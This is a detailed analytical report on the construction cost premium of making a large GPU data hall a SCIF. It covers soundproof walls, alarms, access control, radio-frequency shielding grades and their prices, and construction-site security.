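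Other prices suggest that the updated figures are too high. The National Security Agency priced the SCIF-standard offices in its records center at $560.58 per square foot. If the Corps' factor of 0.70 applied to those offices, ordinary offices there would have cost about $330 per square foot, far below the $503 in the 2026 guidance. The comparison is imperfect because the agency published its estimate in 2021 and may have started from an older, lower office price. The agency may also have budgeted some of the security systems as equipment, which would leave them out of the $560.58.

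Adamo Security's prices point the same way. Its 8,000-square-foot SCIFs can cost less than $300 per square foot in total. For the 7,500-square-foot SCIF in the Corps' example, the updated model adds about $490 per square foot for construction, before the cost of the building or of security staff. Adamo's figure is for a favorable commercial job and the Corps' is for a military one, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The model is more useful for identifying what drives the premium than for estimating it in dollars.

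### What replaced the bulletin

The bulletin expired on October 1, 2014, but in a January 2015 bulletin on roles and responsibilities, the Corps still told planners to complete "the SCIF costing model" once they knew the SCIF's area and had finished the risk assessment. It warned that SCIF costs could otherwise be "vastly understated". The 2015 bulletin contains no new factors and expired in January 2017.

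Current guidance has no equivalent table. Under the Department of Defense's February 2026 guidance, which is not mandatory, planners adjust a building's price for size, location, inflation, new technology, design uncertainty, historic architecture and difficult sites. They list any other costs separately, presumably including a SCIF's extra costs, and explain them in notes.

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 SCIF criteria, planners work out each project's requirements and budget for those. Before they fix the budget, they are supposed to know the type of wall, the sound rating, any shielding or filters, and the restrictions on workers and materials. Much of this comes from the preliminary construction security plan. This approach should produce better estimates than a multiplier, but planners need answers from the accrediting official and the TEMPEST specialist much earlier.

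The existing document most similar to the Corps' table may be the department's security engineering planning manual, UFC 4-020-01. According to the 2023 criteria, it gives the cost of security measures as percentage increases over conventional construction. But it covers protection against attackers and terrorism in general, so its percentages are not SCIF premiums.

Each service also has its own procedures. The Army uses the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *SCIF Security, Planning, Design, and Construction Tasks* (2022), a spreadsheet of steps and responsibilities. The Navy has an instruction on the same subject, listed as NAVFACINST 4700.1A in a briefing by NAVFAC Far East (2024), part of the Navy's construction command. The Air Force follows the task list of whichever service manages its construction.

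The Corps must include someone from its Protective Design Center in Omaha on the team for every SCIF project it carries out. The 2012 bulletin named the center as the contact for questions about the model, so the center may still have an unpublished working version.

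## Soundproof walls, alarms and access control

Nearly every SCIF has a perimeter that muffles speech, an intrusion alarm, and doors that only authorized people can open, whether or not it needs radio-frequency shielding. The rules for all three are public and quite detailed, but most of the prices aren't public. Even so, the rules and some arithmetic show that several of these items cost too little to matter much for a data hall.

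### The wall

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests three designs for a SCIF wall. Wall A, the standard one, is a stud wall with one layer of ⅝-inch gypsum board on the outside and two on the inside. The seams of the two inner layers must not line up. Insulation fills the space between the studs, fastened so it can't slump and leave a gap at the top. Sealant closes the joints where the wall meets the floor and ceiling.

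The wall has to run from the "true floor" (the structural slab) to the "true ceiling" (the underside of the slab or roof above). An ordinary office partition often stops at the suspended ceiling, leaving a gap that sound and intruders can pass through. The builder also has to finish and paint the wall over its full height, including the part above the ceiling tiles. The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-05* (2023) requires the perimeter to show visible evidence of a covert break-in, and a patched hole is presumably easier to spot in a painted wall.

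Walls B and C are harder to cut through than Wall A. Wall B adds steel mesh, which the builder welds or screws to the inner side of the studs every six inches. Wall C has a layer of plywood instead. In the United States, open storage without security in depth requires Wall B or C. Closed storage, continuous operation, and open storage with security in depth need only Wall A. A data hall would normally be open storage, so the choice of wall may depend on whether the site has a fence with a controlled gate, as many data centers do.

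None of these designs is required. A concrete wall can also meet the standard if the accrediting official agrees, according to Adamo Security's *Understand ICD 705 acoustic requirements and avoid common mitigation mistakes*. A hall with precast concrete walls might need little more than sealed joints and openings. Stud walls in a data hall may be unusually high, and the Department of Defense notes that such walls may need larger or thicker studs to keep them from bending. A wall with these studs exceeds the SCIF standard, but it shouldn't need a waiver because the reason is structural.

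The builder can't recess power sockets, electrical panels or fire-extinguisher cabinets into a soundproofed perimeter wall. Cables and pipes have to run along its surface, or inside a second, thinner wall in front of it.

### Sound ratings, doors and ducts

A SCIF perimeter normally has to reach Sound Group 3, which corresponds to a sound transmission class (STC) of 45. At that rating, someone outside can faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Areas with amplified sound, such as conference rooms with speakerphones or video calls, need Sound Group 4, or STC 50, which makes even loud singing or a brass instrument faint or inaudible. Raising a wall from STC 45 to STC 50 takes a fourth layer of gypsum board. Both ratings are meant to prevent accidental overhearing and don't protect against listening devices.

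Doors are difficult to soundproof. A solid-core wooden door 1¾ inches thick, the minimum in the specification, reaches STC 38 at best, and a two-inch door reaches 42, according to Cofer and Rau. An opening of just 1% around a door can let half the sound through. Builders can buy an acoustic door complete with frame, seals and hinges. These doors are much heavier than ordinary ones, so the wall around them needs extra structural support. The Department of Defense tells designers to specify a laboratory rating of STC 50 where the perimeter needs 45, and 55 where it needs 50, to leave a margin for installation. A vestibule with two doors can sometimes replace one acoustic door.

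Inspectors don't always require the finished SCIF to meet the exact sound rating. Cofer and Rau explain that the standard field test has a tolerance of five points, so a door that measures 40 on site passes as 45.

Builders have to keep intruders from entering through ducts and speech from traveling along them. If an opening is larger than 96 square inches and at least six inches in both dimensions, the builder has to block it with steel bars, mesh or closely spaced metal baffles, and add an inspection hatch. To stop speech, the builder installs a silencer or a Z-shaped section with sound-absorbing walls. The suggested Z-duct has an acoustic lining, which the Defense Department's mechanical rules forbid, so military projects need double-walled duct instead.

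These devices obstruct airflow, and the Department of Defense warns that the back-pressure can significantly affect the ventilation design. This is a minor problem for an office, but a data hall that cools its servers by blowing outside air through the perimeter could need stronger fans and many large openings, each with bars and a silencer. A hall that recirculates its air and removes heat through water pipes would avoid most of this expense. The builder would only have to seal the pipes on both sides of the wall and, for metal pipes, add grounding or a non-conducting section. The cooling design could therefore affect the SCIF premium more than the wall does.

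### What the wall costs

The only public unit price found for a SCIF wall is from April 1999. Schneider's *DCID 1/21 Quick Reference SCIF Construction Guide* (1999) lists $19.10 per linear foot, finished and installed, for an eight-foot-high wall with staggered studs, insulation and one layer of ½-inch gypsum board on each side. A second layer of board cost about $0.75 per square foot. Both prices were national averages from the Means guide, a commercial book of construction prices.

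That wall has one fewer layer of board than Wall A. Adding the layer raises the price to $25.10 per linear foot, or about $3.14 per square foot of wall. The board is also slightly thinner than the current specification requires, and the price does not include steel mesh or plywood. Estimators who subscribe to the Means data can look up a current equivalent, but I found no free source for one.

Using a current price instead of the 1999 one would probably add little to the cost per square foot of a data hall. A square hall of 40,000 square feet with walls 20 feet high has 800 feet of wall, which would cost about $50,000 at the 1999 price, or $1.26 per square foot of floor. Prices would have to be eight times as high for the wall to cost $10 per square foot of floor. Taller studs and steel mesh would move the cost closer to that figure, but an ordinary data hall also has walls, so only part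 of the cost counts toward the SCIF premium.

The roof could add more to the cost than the walls. Ceilings and floors have to meet the same standards as walls, and in a single-story hall, each extra dollar per square foot of roof adds a dollar to the cost per square foot of floor. A concrete roof may pass as it is, but a light steel one might need another layer underneath. I found no public price for adding that layer.

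The 1999 price also gives some reason to doubt the Army Corps of Engineers' cost model. For a SCIF without shielding, the model adds 30% of the office price, mainly for soundproofing. In the Corps' example, that is about $76 per square foot, or $568,000 for the 7,500-square-foot SCIF. If that SCIF were square, it would have about 346 feet of outer wall, and the allowance would come to $1,640 per foot. This is 65 times the 1999 price of an eight-foot wall, and inflation explains only a small part of the difference. The allowance presumably also covers doors, ducts, ceilings and sound-rated rooms inside the SCIF, all of which a brigade headquarters would have. Even so, it looks generous, and it would make little sense for a data hall with a few doors and no meeting rooms.

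### Whether a data hall needs soundproofing

Skipping the soundproofing in a data center seems reasonable, and the rules partly allow it. People rarely have reason to hold classified conversations among the servers, and the fans would drown out much of what they said.

The specification exempts closed storage areas from all acoustic requirements if they don't need a discussion area. A hall accredited for open storage doesn't qualify, so its walls have no clear exemption. But perimeter doors in a declared non-discussion area need no acoustic rating, whatever the type of storage, though the Department of Defense also requires an alarm there.

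The accrediting official can't grant a waiver to fill that gap, but can approve a *mitigation*, a verifiable alternative that protects at least as well as the standard. (There are limits. A builder can't replace the approved combination lock with an untested one, for example.)

Fan noise might qualify as a mitigation. The wall weakens speech and noise together, so an eavesdropper outside would have about as much trouble picking out words as someone inside. Schneider set a loose precedent by including a radio, tape player or CD player among the acoustic measures on the 1999 checklist. But fans stop for maintenance, and liquid-cooled servers can be quieter. Banning classified conversation in the hall is probably easier to defend than relying on the noise.

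Dropping the acoustic requirement for the data hall might save some insulation and sealant in the walls. The three layers of gypsum board would probably stay, because they also add rigidity and the perimeter still has to resist intruders. The larger savings would be at the openings, where the hall could have ordinary steel doors and ducts without silencers. It could also have roll-up doors, which are useful for bringing in truckloads of server racks. The Department of Defense allows roll-up doors only in non-discussion areas because builders can't soundproof them.

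Beside the hall, a control room or office where people discuss SCI needs STC 45. A meeting room with video calls needs STC 50, and Cofer and Rau apply the higher rating to any training or conference room where several people talk. If the hall isn't soundproof, the wall between it and these rooms would have to block the sound. That could require a few hundred feet of better wall and a handful of acoustic doors, but most of the hall's perimeter wouldn't need upgrading. A control room where operators only watch temperatures and power loads has no classified conversation to protect.

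### Alarms

A SCIF needs a working intrusion detection system whenever nobody is inside. Even a continuous operation SCIF, which is always staffed, must have one installed.

Every perimeter door has a high-security switch, which detects the door opening, and a motion sensor nearby. Windows less than 18 feet above the ground need alarms, as do roof hatches and other openings large enough for a person. Inside, the designer puts motion sensors where an intruder would have to pass, such as a corridor leading to the classified equipment. They don't have to cover the whole floor, and sites in the United States normally don't need them under a raised floor or above a false ceiling. The number of sensors depends more on doors and routes than on floor area, so a large open hall needs relatively few for its size.

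Data halls may have more trouble with false alarms because hot moving air can set off infrared motion sensors. The limit is one false alarm per 30 days in each separately alarmed zone, and anything above that requires a technical investigation. In commercial buildings, installers often reduce false alarms with a sensor that combines two technologies and sounds the alarm only when both detect something, but in a SCIF each technology must be able to trigger the alarm by itself. Finding sensors and positions that work in a hot aisle may take some experimenting.

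All the sensors connect to a control unit inside the SCIF, and only SCIF staff can arm or disarm it. The line from the control unit to the monitoring station must use certified encryption. Sensor cables normally stay inside the SCIF, but if one has to leave, the installer can encrypt its signal or run it through metal conduit with permanently sealed joints. The system also needs 24 hours of backup power. A data center already has generators, so four hours of batteries are enough to cover the changeover. For sites in the United States, the installer must be a US company using US citizens, and on Defense Department projects they must also pass a trustworthiness check.

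A SCIF may have fewer cameras than an ordinary data center, where commercial operators often put them in the server aisles. The Department of Defense prohibits cameras inside the perimeter and any outside that can see in, although a camera may watch the main entrance from outside. The intelligence community's specification is slightly more flexible, since the accrediting official can approve video monitoring with suitable countermeasures. Either way, the owner saves a little on cameras but may need more people to supervise technicians.

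We found no independent public price for a SCIF alarm system. The closest figure for a large building is the antiterrorism line on the National Security Agency's budget forms, which comes to about $19 per square foot for East Campus Building 4 and $37 for Building 5. Those amounts could be too high as estimates of alarm costs because they include protection unrelated to SCIFs, or too low because some of the security equipment is probably in another budget.

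### Response times and guards

When an alarm goes off at a closed storage SCIF in the United States, responders have 15 minutes to get there. They also have 15 minutes to reach an open storage SCIF with security in depth, but only five minutes to reach one without it.

If guards take a minute to set off and then drive at 30 miles per hour, they can reach a building two miles away in five minutes, or one seven miles away in 15. With a 15-minute limit, a military base's police or a local security firm could cover the hall along with other buildings, but a five-minute limit practically requires guards on the site or next door, day and night.

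Keeping one guard on duty all the time takes 8,760 hours a year, or nearly five full-time employees at 1,800 hours each. At an assumed $50 per hour, including overhead, that costs $438,000 a year. This is an operating cost, not part of the construction premium, but it affects what is worth building. If the accrediting official accepts a fence with a controlled gate as security in depth, it could allow a 15-minute response and let the builder use Wall A instead of Wall B. At a commercial data center that already has a fence and guards, the baseline includes most of this cost.

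An unstaffed hall would still need people cleared for SCI on call, even if it had guards, because one of them has to inspect the hall and reset the alarm system after an alarm. If the system stops working, either cleared staff have to stay inside or guards have to keep watch around the outside until it works again.

### Doors, locks and entry

Each SCIF has one primary door, where staff check visitors. It needs an approved deadbolt, an approved combination lock and an access control device. The Department of Defense requires at least a card reader with a keypad. Under the broader rules that Cofer and Rau describe, a person who recognizes everyone can control access instead, and an automated system must combine at least two of badge, PIN and biometrics.

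The accrediting official may allow secondary entrances, each with its own deadbolt and reader. Emergency exits have no handle or lock on the outside, and their alarms stay on 24 hours a day, even when the SCIF is occupied. All perimeter doors need automatic closers, and any hinges accessible from outside need pins that an intruder can't remove. Double doors would be convenient for moving racks, but they are discouraged on military projects. If a hall has them, each half needs its own alarm switch, and one half needs bolts at the top and bottom to hold it in place.

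Building codes determine how many emergency exits a big hall needs, so the builder can't save money by leaving some out. An ordinary hall would have the same exits. The premium is therefore the difference in price between a SCIF door and an ordinary exterior one, plus the alarm sensors.

The entrance should have a vestibule where practical, so nobody outside can see in when the door opens. Cofer and Rau point out that the vestibule doesn't have to be a mantrap, a small lobby whose two doors can't be open at once. Many data centers already have a mantrap and badge and biometric readers, so their additional cost would be fairly small. It would cover approved locks, encrypted lines for the access data, a secure place for the access control computer, and metal lockers outside the entrance for phones.

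### Costs that repeat

Strategic Solutions Unlimited says the front door, the access control system and the alarm system cost the same for a shipping container as for a massive building. That is roughly true of the front door and the control unit, but not of the sensors or the other doors.

| How often the cost occurs | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Once per SCIF | Primary door and combination lock, vestibule, alarm control unit, encrypted alarm line, backup power, phone lockers |
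| Per entrance | Card reader and keypad |
| Per perimeter door | Door and frame, closer, secure hinges, deadbolt, alarm switch, motion sensor |
| Per alarm zone | Its own section of the control unit, additional motion sensors |
| Per duct or pipe | Sealing; for large ducts, bars, inspection hatch and silencer |
| Per foot of wall | Gypsum board, insulation and sealant; mesh or plywood without security in depth |

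The only independent public price found for any of these is for the 1999 wall. Adamo Security's published prices for whole SCIFs imply a fixed cost of about $123,000 per project. That also has to cover design, project management and security oversight, so the one-time equipment probably costs well under $100,000, at least in a simple SCIF.

The doors probably add less than $10 per square foot. If the 40,000-square-foot hall has eight perimeter doors, they would have to cost $400,000 more than ordinary ones to add that much, or $50,000 more each. That seems unlikely even for a heavy acoustic door with its locks and sensors, and a hall where nobody discusses SCI could do without the acoustic rating.

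Splitting the same space into several SCIFs would cost more. Four separately accredited halls need four primary doors and four sets of entry equipment, although neighboring SCIFs can share a control unit if they serve the same agency or have a sharing agreement. The Department of Defense advises planners to merge SCIFs within a building wherever the users' work allows it, partly to save on security systems. Compartmented areas inside a merged SCIF can keep programs separate without their own alarms, and areas where nobody discusses the material need no soundproofing.

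## Radio-frequency shielding

The constantly changing currents in a working computer make its wires act as small antennas, and soundproof walls and alarms don't stop the radio waves they emit. Someone nearby with a sensitive receiver might pick up these signals and reconstruct some of the data. Signals can also leave the building along power cables, pipes and ducts. TEMPEST measures address both routes, and the most expensive is a metal enclosure around the whole room.

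Radio-frequency shielding has the widest cost range of any physical measure in a SCIF. For a large hall, the lightest shielded enclosure probably costs a few dollars per square foot of floor, while the heaviest costs close to $300.

### How metal weakens a signal

When a radio wave hits a metal sheet, it drives currents in the metal. These currents reflect much of the wave and turn some of the rest into heat, so only a little comes out on the other side. Engineers express the reduction, or attenuation, in decibels (dB):

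attenuation in dB = 20 × log₁₀(field strength without the shield ÷ field strength with it)

Every 20 dB of shielding divides the field strength by ten. A 30 dB shield lets through about 3% of the field, an 80 dB shield 0.01%, and a 100 dB shield 0.001%. Suppose the field in the parking lot outside an unshielded hall is 1,000 times as strong as the weakest field an eavesdropper can use. A 60 dB shield would reduce it to that limit, and an 80 dB shield would reduce it to a tenth of that limit.

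Fairly thin steel can provide the shielding. *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities* (IIT Research Institute, 1980), a study of military command and communications buildings, calculates that a steel sheet 1.2 millimeters thick absorbs about 80 dB at 10 kilohertz, and one 1.9 millimeters thick about 120 dB. The weak points are the seams between sheets and the openings for people, power and air, and most of the money goes into those.

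### From foil to welded steel

The lightest grade of shielding is a layer of foil inside the wall. The builder puts it on the secure side, between the two layers of gypsum board, and folds it six to eight inches onto the floor and ceiling. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) points out that the screws for the second layer of board weaken the shield by going straight through the foil. The foil product named in the SCIF specification also can't reach 100 dB of shielding above 1.5 gigahertz, even when the manufacturer tests a small sample in ideal conditions. The specification sets no performance target for the foil.

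The Department of Defense has a more thorough version. If a project needs radio-frequency protection, the doors must be steel with conductive gaskets, and the shielding must form a continuous electrical connection across every joint. The builder may also have to cover the floor and ceiling, making a six-sided enclosure, though still one of light materials. The department suggests building a second, thinner wall in front of the foil so that hanging a shelf later doesn't damage the shielding.

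A heavier grade of shielding follows NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency specification that is not public. According to In Compliance Magazine, it requires six-sided enclosures with attenuation of up to 100 dB at 10 gigahertz and covers frequencies down to 1 kilohertz. The enclosures are often built from modular metal panels, and they also need shielded doors, filters on the electrical lines, and treated openings for ducts and pipes.

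The heaviest grade of shielding is steel plate with every seam welded. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019) recommend plate 3 to 6 millimeters thick for sites that can tolerate only seconds of interruption.

Some buildings combine shielding grades. ETS-Lindgren's *Public Utility Project* (2025) describes a two-story shielded facility of about 84,000 square feet, with steel-clad modular panels for walls and a welded steel floor. *In Compliance Magazine* mentions a private company that had more than 100,000 square feet protected against electromagnetic pulse. Neither source gives a price, but contractors can clearly build a shield around an entire data hall. WBDG, an online guide to building design, lists conductive paint as another shielding material and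 electrically conductive concrete as an emerging option.

In Compliance Magazine reports that project documents often cite the SCIF specification and NSA 94-106 as if they were interchangeable. The documents can also require special doors and filters in a room with foil only in its walls, where they add little attenuation because the signal can leave through the ceiling. The magazine advises owners to hire a shielding expert, though it writes for the industry that would benefit from this advice. Still, a contractor who prices a foil wall and then discovers a 100 dB requirement will have based the estimate on the wrong type of construction.

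### Doors, filters, vents and pipes

A shielded door needs metal contact all the way around, usually from springy metal fingers or a conductive gasket. At busy entrances, CISA recommends two doors separated by a metal-lined vestibule, with an interlock that lets only one open at a time. Some designs have a metal knife-edge that fits into a slot in the frame. The Department of Defense warns that the raised sill on such a door may violate accessibility rules, and that a temporary ramp doesn't solve the problem. A raised sill would also make it harder to roll in a loaded server rack.

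Power cables need filters that pass the ordinary 60-hertz current and block higher frequencies. The cost of these filters depends on the hall's power, not its area. At 480 volts, 20 megawatts of computers draw about 24,000 amperes on each of three phases. Carrying that current takes sixty 400-ampere feeders, with a filter on every conductor. Doubling the power of a hall without enlarging it would require about twice as much filter capacity, but the walls would cost the same.

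The Department of Defense notes that an uninterruptible power supply inside the perimeter may make power filters unnecessary. A data center has these supplies anyway, so putting them inside the SCIF could save a good deal on filters, but it would also bring more equipment and maintenance workers into the secure area.

Data cables are easier. Optical fiber without any metal in it doesn't conduct stray electrical signals, so it needs only a narrow metal tube where it passes through the shield. The tube works as a *waveguide below cutoff*, which means it is too narrow for the wave to travel through. For a tube full of air, CISA gives an approximate formula:

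cutoff frequency in hertz = 150,000,000 ÷ width in meters

A tube 10 centimeters wide blocks frequencies below about 1.5 gigahertz, and one 1 centimeter wide blocks those below about 15 gigahertz. The tube also has to be more than five times as long as it is wide. A ventilation opening has to carry far more air than one narrow tube can, so builders fill it with a honeycomb of narrow tubes. The honeycomb resists airflow, so designers have to make the opening larger.

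A hall that cools its servers with outside air would need a lot of this honeycomb. Water cooling avoids most of it, and most of the duct silencers in a soundproof hall. The builder welds each metal pipe to the shield all the way around. Water lowers a tube's cutoff frequency, so the engineer can't use the formula for air unchanged on a cooling pipe.

### Who decides, and what distance is worth

A certified TEMPEST technical authority reviews each project. During planning, the site security manager submits a questionnaire about the site and equipment, with site and floor plans if the authority needs them. The authority recommends the most cost-effective measures that would be sufficient. The accrediting official must approve the expensive ones, including shielded enclosures and filters. Cofer and Rau warn that a facility won't be accredited if it leaves out a required measure.

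The authority may also consider the *inspectable space*, the area around the equipment where an eavesdropper couldn't practically operate or where the government has the legal power to find and remove one. A large inspectable space helps because signals weaken with distance. In open air, beyond the immediate surroundings of the source, field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so compared with its strength at 10 meters, a signal is 20 dB weaker at 100 meters and 40 dB weaker at a kilometer. Distance therefore gives a hall in the middle of a large base some of the protection that a hall on a city street has to buy.

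Distance can't replace a 100 dB enclosure, because a signal would have to travel 100,000 times as far to be weakened by the same amount. Distance also weakens signals less when they follow a pipe or cable, so metal pipes need grounding or a non-conducting section even in an unshielded SCIF.

The Department of Defense's 2023 criteria normally require only *red/black separation* on a military base in the United States. This means keeping equipment and wiring that carry unencrypted classified information ("red") apart from equipment and wiring that carry encrypted or unclassified information ("black"). A site may need further measures if it is off base or abroad, is close to a foreign organization, or shares a wall, floor or ceiling with a non-government tenant.

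Shielding has become more common than those criteria suggest. Cofer and Rau told Navy engineers in October 2022 that shielding requirements were increasing. A month later, according to Adamo Security's *Why radio frequency shielding is an increasingly important part of SCIF*, the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a memo requiring shielding on the floors, walls, windows and doors of every SCIF, but quickly rescinded it. In July 2023, two months after the Department of Defense published its criteria, the Navy ordered approved shielding material in all its future and renovated SCIFs, a consultant at Adamo Security reports. The lawyers who told landlords in 2025 that every SCIF needed shielding misstated the general rule, though their claim was true of new Navy SCIFs.

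A shortage of reviewers may be one reason for blanket rules. The Adamo consultant has worked on hundreds of SCIFs but has communicated directly with only one TEMPEST authority. The consultant says this limited contact is partly by design, but it makes it hard for a project team to argue that its site is an exception.

### Why HEMP prices are only a rough guide

Current public prices for TEMPEST enclosures are hard to find. The most detailed figures for large buildings are for protection against high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere. The US military standard for this protection, *MIL-STD-188-125-1, High-Altitude EMP Protection for Fixed Ground-Based Facilities*, applies to data processing centers, among other buildings.

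A HEMP shield keeps an enormous pulse out, while a TEMPEST shield keeps very weak signals in. The same steel box can do both, and CISA lists the containment of classified emissions among a HEMP barrier's benefits. The requirements still differ in ways that affect cost:

| | HEMP protection | TEMPEST shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Typical attenuation | 80 dB up to 1 gigahertz | None specified for foil; up to 100 dB at 10 gigahertz under NSA 94-106 |
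| Width of each ventilation tube | About 10 centimeters | About 1 centimeter |
| Electrical lines | Filters and surge arresters | Filters, if the TEMPEST authority requires them |
| Backup power and cooling | Must survive the pulse | Can stay outside if they carry no classified signals |

A HEMP price therefore includes some things a SCIF doesn't need and leaves out the extra care that high frequencies require. If the baseline already includes HEMP protection, the SCIF premium would cover only improvements such as finer vents and tighter doors.

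### What a shield costs

IIT Research Institute made its estimate for the Defense Nuclear Agency, using December 1979 prices and a hypothetical windowless concrete building in Chicago, 60 feet wide, 200 feet long and 20 feet high. An architecture and engineering firm priced the welded versions. The institute made a rougher estimate for a version with thinner sheets, which workers would overlap, fasten to the concrete with 85,000 powder-driven pins, and spray with zinc at the seams.

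| 12,000 sq ft building, 1979 prices | Cost | Per sq ft of floor | Per sq ft of enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building without a shield | $475,000 | $40 | – |
| Pinned steel shield | $340,000 | $28 | $10 |
| Welded steel shield, inside the walls | $910,000 | $76 | $26 |

(The last column divides the cost by the 34,400 square feet of floor, roof and walls.)

The welded shield cost almost twice as much as the building it protected. Nearly 80% of its direct cost was labor, mostly welding. The agency wanted separate prices for 30, 60 and 100 dB of attenuation, but all three were the same because thin sheets buckle when workers weld them on site, and the thinnest practical sheet was already enough for 100 dB. An owner who asks for less attenuation saves little unless the builder can also switch to a cheaper way of joining the metal.

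The pinned shield was cheaper, but the institute had no experimental evidence that a whole building of this type would work. It worried most that heavy equipment might crack the zinc in the floor, and estimated that a welded floor would add about $100,000. Modern modular panels have a better record, so the pinned shield's price is useful mainly as an indication of how much a builder can save by not welding.

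The study also gives some of the few public prices for shielded doors. A hinged door cost $2,000 plus $500 for installation, and a large sliding cargo door cost $6,000 plus $1,000. Consumer prices have risen about 4.3-fold since then, which would make these doors about $11,000 and $30,000 installed today. The building's seven doors accounted for less than 4% of the welded shield's direct cost. Inspecting the welds and testing the finished shield would have cost about another $44,000. The estimate excludes power filters and surge arresters, and there seems to be no public price for filters of the size a data hall needs.

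The same factor gives a rough current price for shielding a square data hall of 40,000 square feet with 20-foot walls. The walls have an area of 16,000 square feet, and the floor and roof bring the total to 96,000. There is no published price for installing foil, so the table uses an assumed price of $1.50 per square foot, about twice the 1999 price of an extra layer of gypsum board.

| Shield for a 40,000 sq ft hall | Total | Per sq ft of floor |
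|---|---|---|
| Foil in the walls only | $24,000 | $0.60 |
| Foil on all six sides | $144,000 | $3.60 |
| Pinned steel | $4 million | $100 |
| Welded steel | $11 million | $270 |

The prices in the foil rows could easily be several times too low, because they leave out conductive joints, special doors and testing. Even at five times the assumed price, six-sided foil would cost $18 per square foot, about a fifteenth of the price of welded steel. The walls and the doors of an unshielded SCIF this size each probably add less than $10 per square foot. Doubling the spending on both would add far less than choosing steel instead of foil.

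The Army Corps of Engineers' cost model adds $141 per square foot to construction costs for shielding a 65,000-square-foot SCIF at 2014 prices. That falls between the 1980 estimates, which are about $70 for pinned steel and $190 for welded steel when adjusted to the same size and date. The Corps' figure is reasonable for a substantial metal enclosure but far too high for foil, and the model has only one "shielding required" option for both.

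Even welded steel shielding adds only modestly to the cost of a data center. The $11 million shield would add about 5.5% to the hypothetical 20-megawatt data center with a baseline of $200 million, or 2.7% if the same shell had twice the power and baseline cost. Interference Technology, a trade publication, quotes an estimate that protection against electromagnetic pulse adds 5% to 8% to the building cost of a new data center. The agreement is encouraging but partly coincidental, because the quoted estimate includes filters and the $11 million doesn't.

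CISA puts the cost of its highest level of protection at 1% to 5% of the cost of the whole new system, including its electronics, so that percentage doesn't apply to the building cost of a GPU hall.

### Whether to shield an entire GPU hall

Some argue that the most capable AI models are valuable enough to justify a full metal enclosure around every machine that runs them. Security Level 5, a proposed standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, would require shielding. Others argue that distance, the noise of thousands of machines, and shielded racks or small rooms can protect the models well enough for less money. Neither side has published measurements of the signals from a full GPU hall. Governments may have made some, but TEMPEST vulnerabilities tied to a physical location are classified as at least Confidential, so the results would probably stay secret.

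The strongest argument for a full enclosure is that it is practical. Contractors have already shielded buildings larger than the 40,000-square-foot hall, and the budget documents for a computing center at Fort Meade include shielding. CISA notes that ordinary commercial equipment can go inside such a barrier without special protection of its own, which simplifies upgrades to GPUs that owners replace every few years. Without a shield, each new generation might radiate differently and need another TEMPEST review. But these advantages are little help in judging whether an eavesdropper could learn anything without a shield.

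The best argument against shielding is distance, because official policy supports it. For a hall on a large military base in the United States, the Department of Defense normally calls for red/black separation and no shield. The Navy's 2023 order is an exception, though foil might be enough to satisfy it. A commercial campus with a wide fenced area has some of the same advantage, but its owner has less power than a base commander to search a van parked across the road.

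The argument that noise from other machines would hide any one machine's signal is weaker. If 10,000 machines radiate equally strong and unrelated signals, the signal from any one of them is about 40 dB weaker than the total. But an eavesdropper can point an antenna at the machines nearest the wall. If a signal repeats, the eavesdropper can also average out the noise, and averaging 10,000 aligned repetitions recovers the whole 40 dB. GPUs reuse the same model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so some of their signals may well repeat. Many GPUs also work in step during training, so their signals may not be unrelated. How much this would help a real eavesdropper is unknown, but an accrediting official would have good reason not to rely on noise alone.

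The risk from a leak also depends on how much data an eavesdropper needs. Suppose a leak reveals 10,000 bits per second, an arbitrary figure. Copying a terabyte of model weights would take about 25 years, while a page of an intelligence report would take two or three seconds and a 256-bit encryption key a fraction of a second. If leaks are this slow, the weights are less exposed than the keys and the reports, and the building is a SCIF because it handles those reports.

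This favors shielding a small room for the most sensitive equipment, such as encryption devices and operators' screens. A 2,000-square-foot room with 12-foot walls has about 6,100 square feet of surface, so welded steel would cost about $700,000 instead of $11 million. But the GPUs, which also handle the reports unencrypted, would be outside the shielded room.

The GPUs could be housed in shielded racks, which CISA recommends as an alternative to shielded rooms or buildings. CISA also accepts metal boxes connected by optical fiber in place of a single large barrier. Whether shielded racks save money depends on the number of racks. A rack 2 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 7.5 feet high has 106 square feet of surface. Spreading the 20 megawatts over 1,000 racks of 20 kilowatts each would require shielding 106,000 square feet, more than the surface of the whole hall. Using 160 racks of 125 kilowatts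 each, closer to recent GPU systems, would reduce that to about 17,000 square feet. Each rack would still need its own tight door, power filters and cooling connections, and there is no public price for any of these at that power. Technicians would also have to close each rack properly after repairing it.

Building the hall before deciding whether it needs a shield is risky. In IIT Research Institute's estimate, adding a welded shield to an existing building cost $1,455,000, which was 60% more than putting one in a new building, largely because workers had to tear out and replace the interior walls, ducts and wiring. That was slightly more than the price of a new building with a shield included. A working GPU hall would also have to shut down during the work.

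## Watching the construction site and using cleared workers

Walls, alarms and shielding protect a finished SCIF, but they may not help if someone hid a listening device in the walls during construction. In the 1980s, the United States discovered that Soviet workers had built such devices into its new embassy in Moscow. Construction security consists of the checks, guards and technicians that make it harder to plant devices while a facility is being built.

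At an ordinary site in the United States, many of these measures are optional and most are cheap. On an AI campus, they could cost from a few dollars to several hundred dollars per square foot of SCIF, depending mainly on whether the accrediting official applies them to the whole site or only to the secure part.

### The construction security plan

Every SCIF project needs a construction security plan. The site security manager writes it, and the accrediting official has to approve it before the owner awards the construction contract. *Concept to Clearance* (2026), a presentation from the Society of American Military Engineers, lists starting the plan as a pre-planning step. Contractors can then include the cost of following the plan in their bids. If the rules arrive after the award, the owner has to negotiate that cost with a contractor who no longer has competitors.

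The plan sets out who may enter the site, how guards check people and vehicles, and how the contractor handles drawings. If the official requires more, it also covers how to inspect and store materials and how to watch workers.

The Department of Defense restricts drawings and any other documents that identify a SCIF and show where it is. Nobody may post such a drawing on an unclassified website or send it over the internet without encryption. With the security manager's approval, architects can label the space "Restricted Area" or use a similarly vague label, which probably saves a lot of trouble on a project with dozens of subcontractors.

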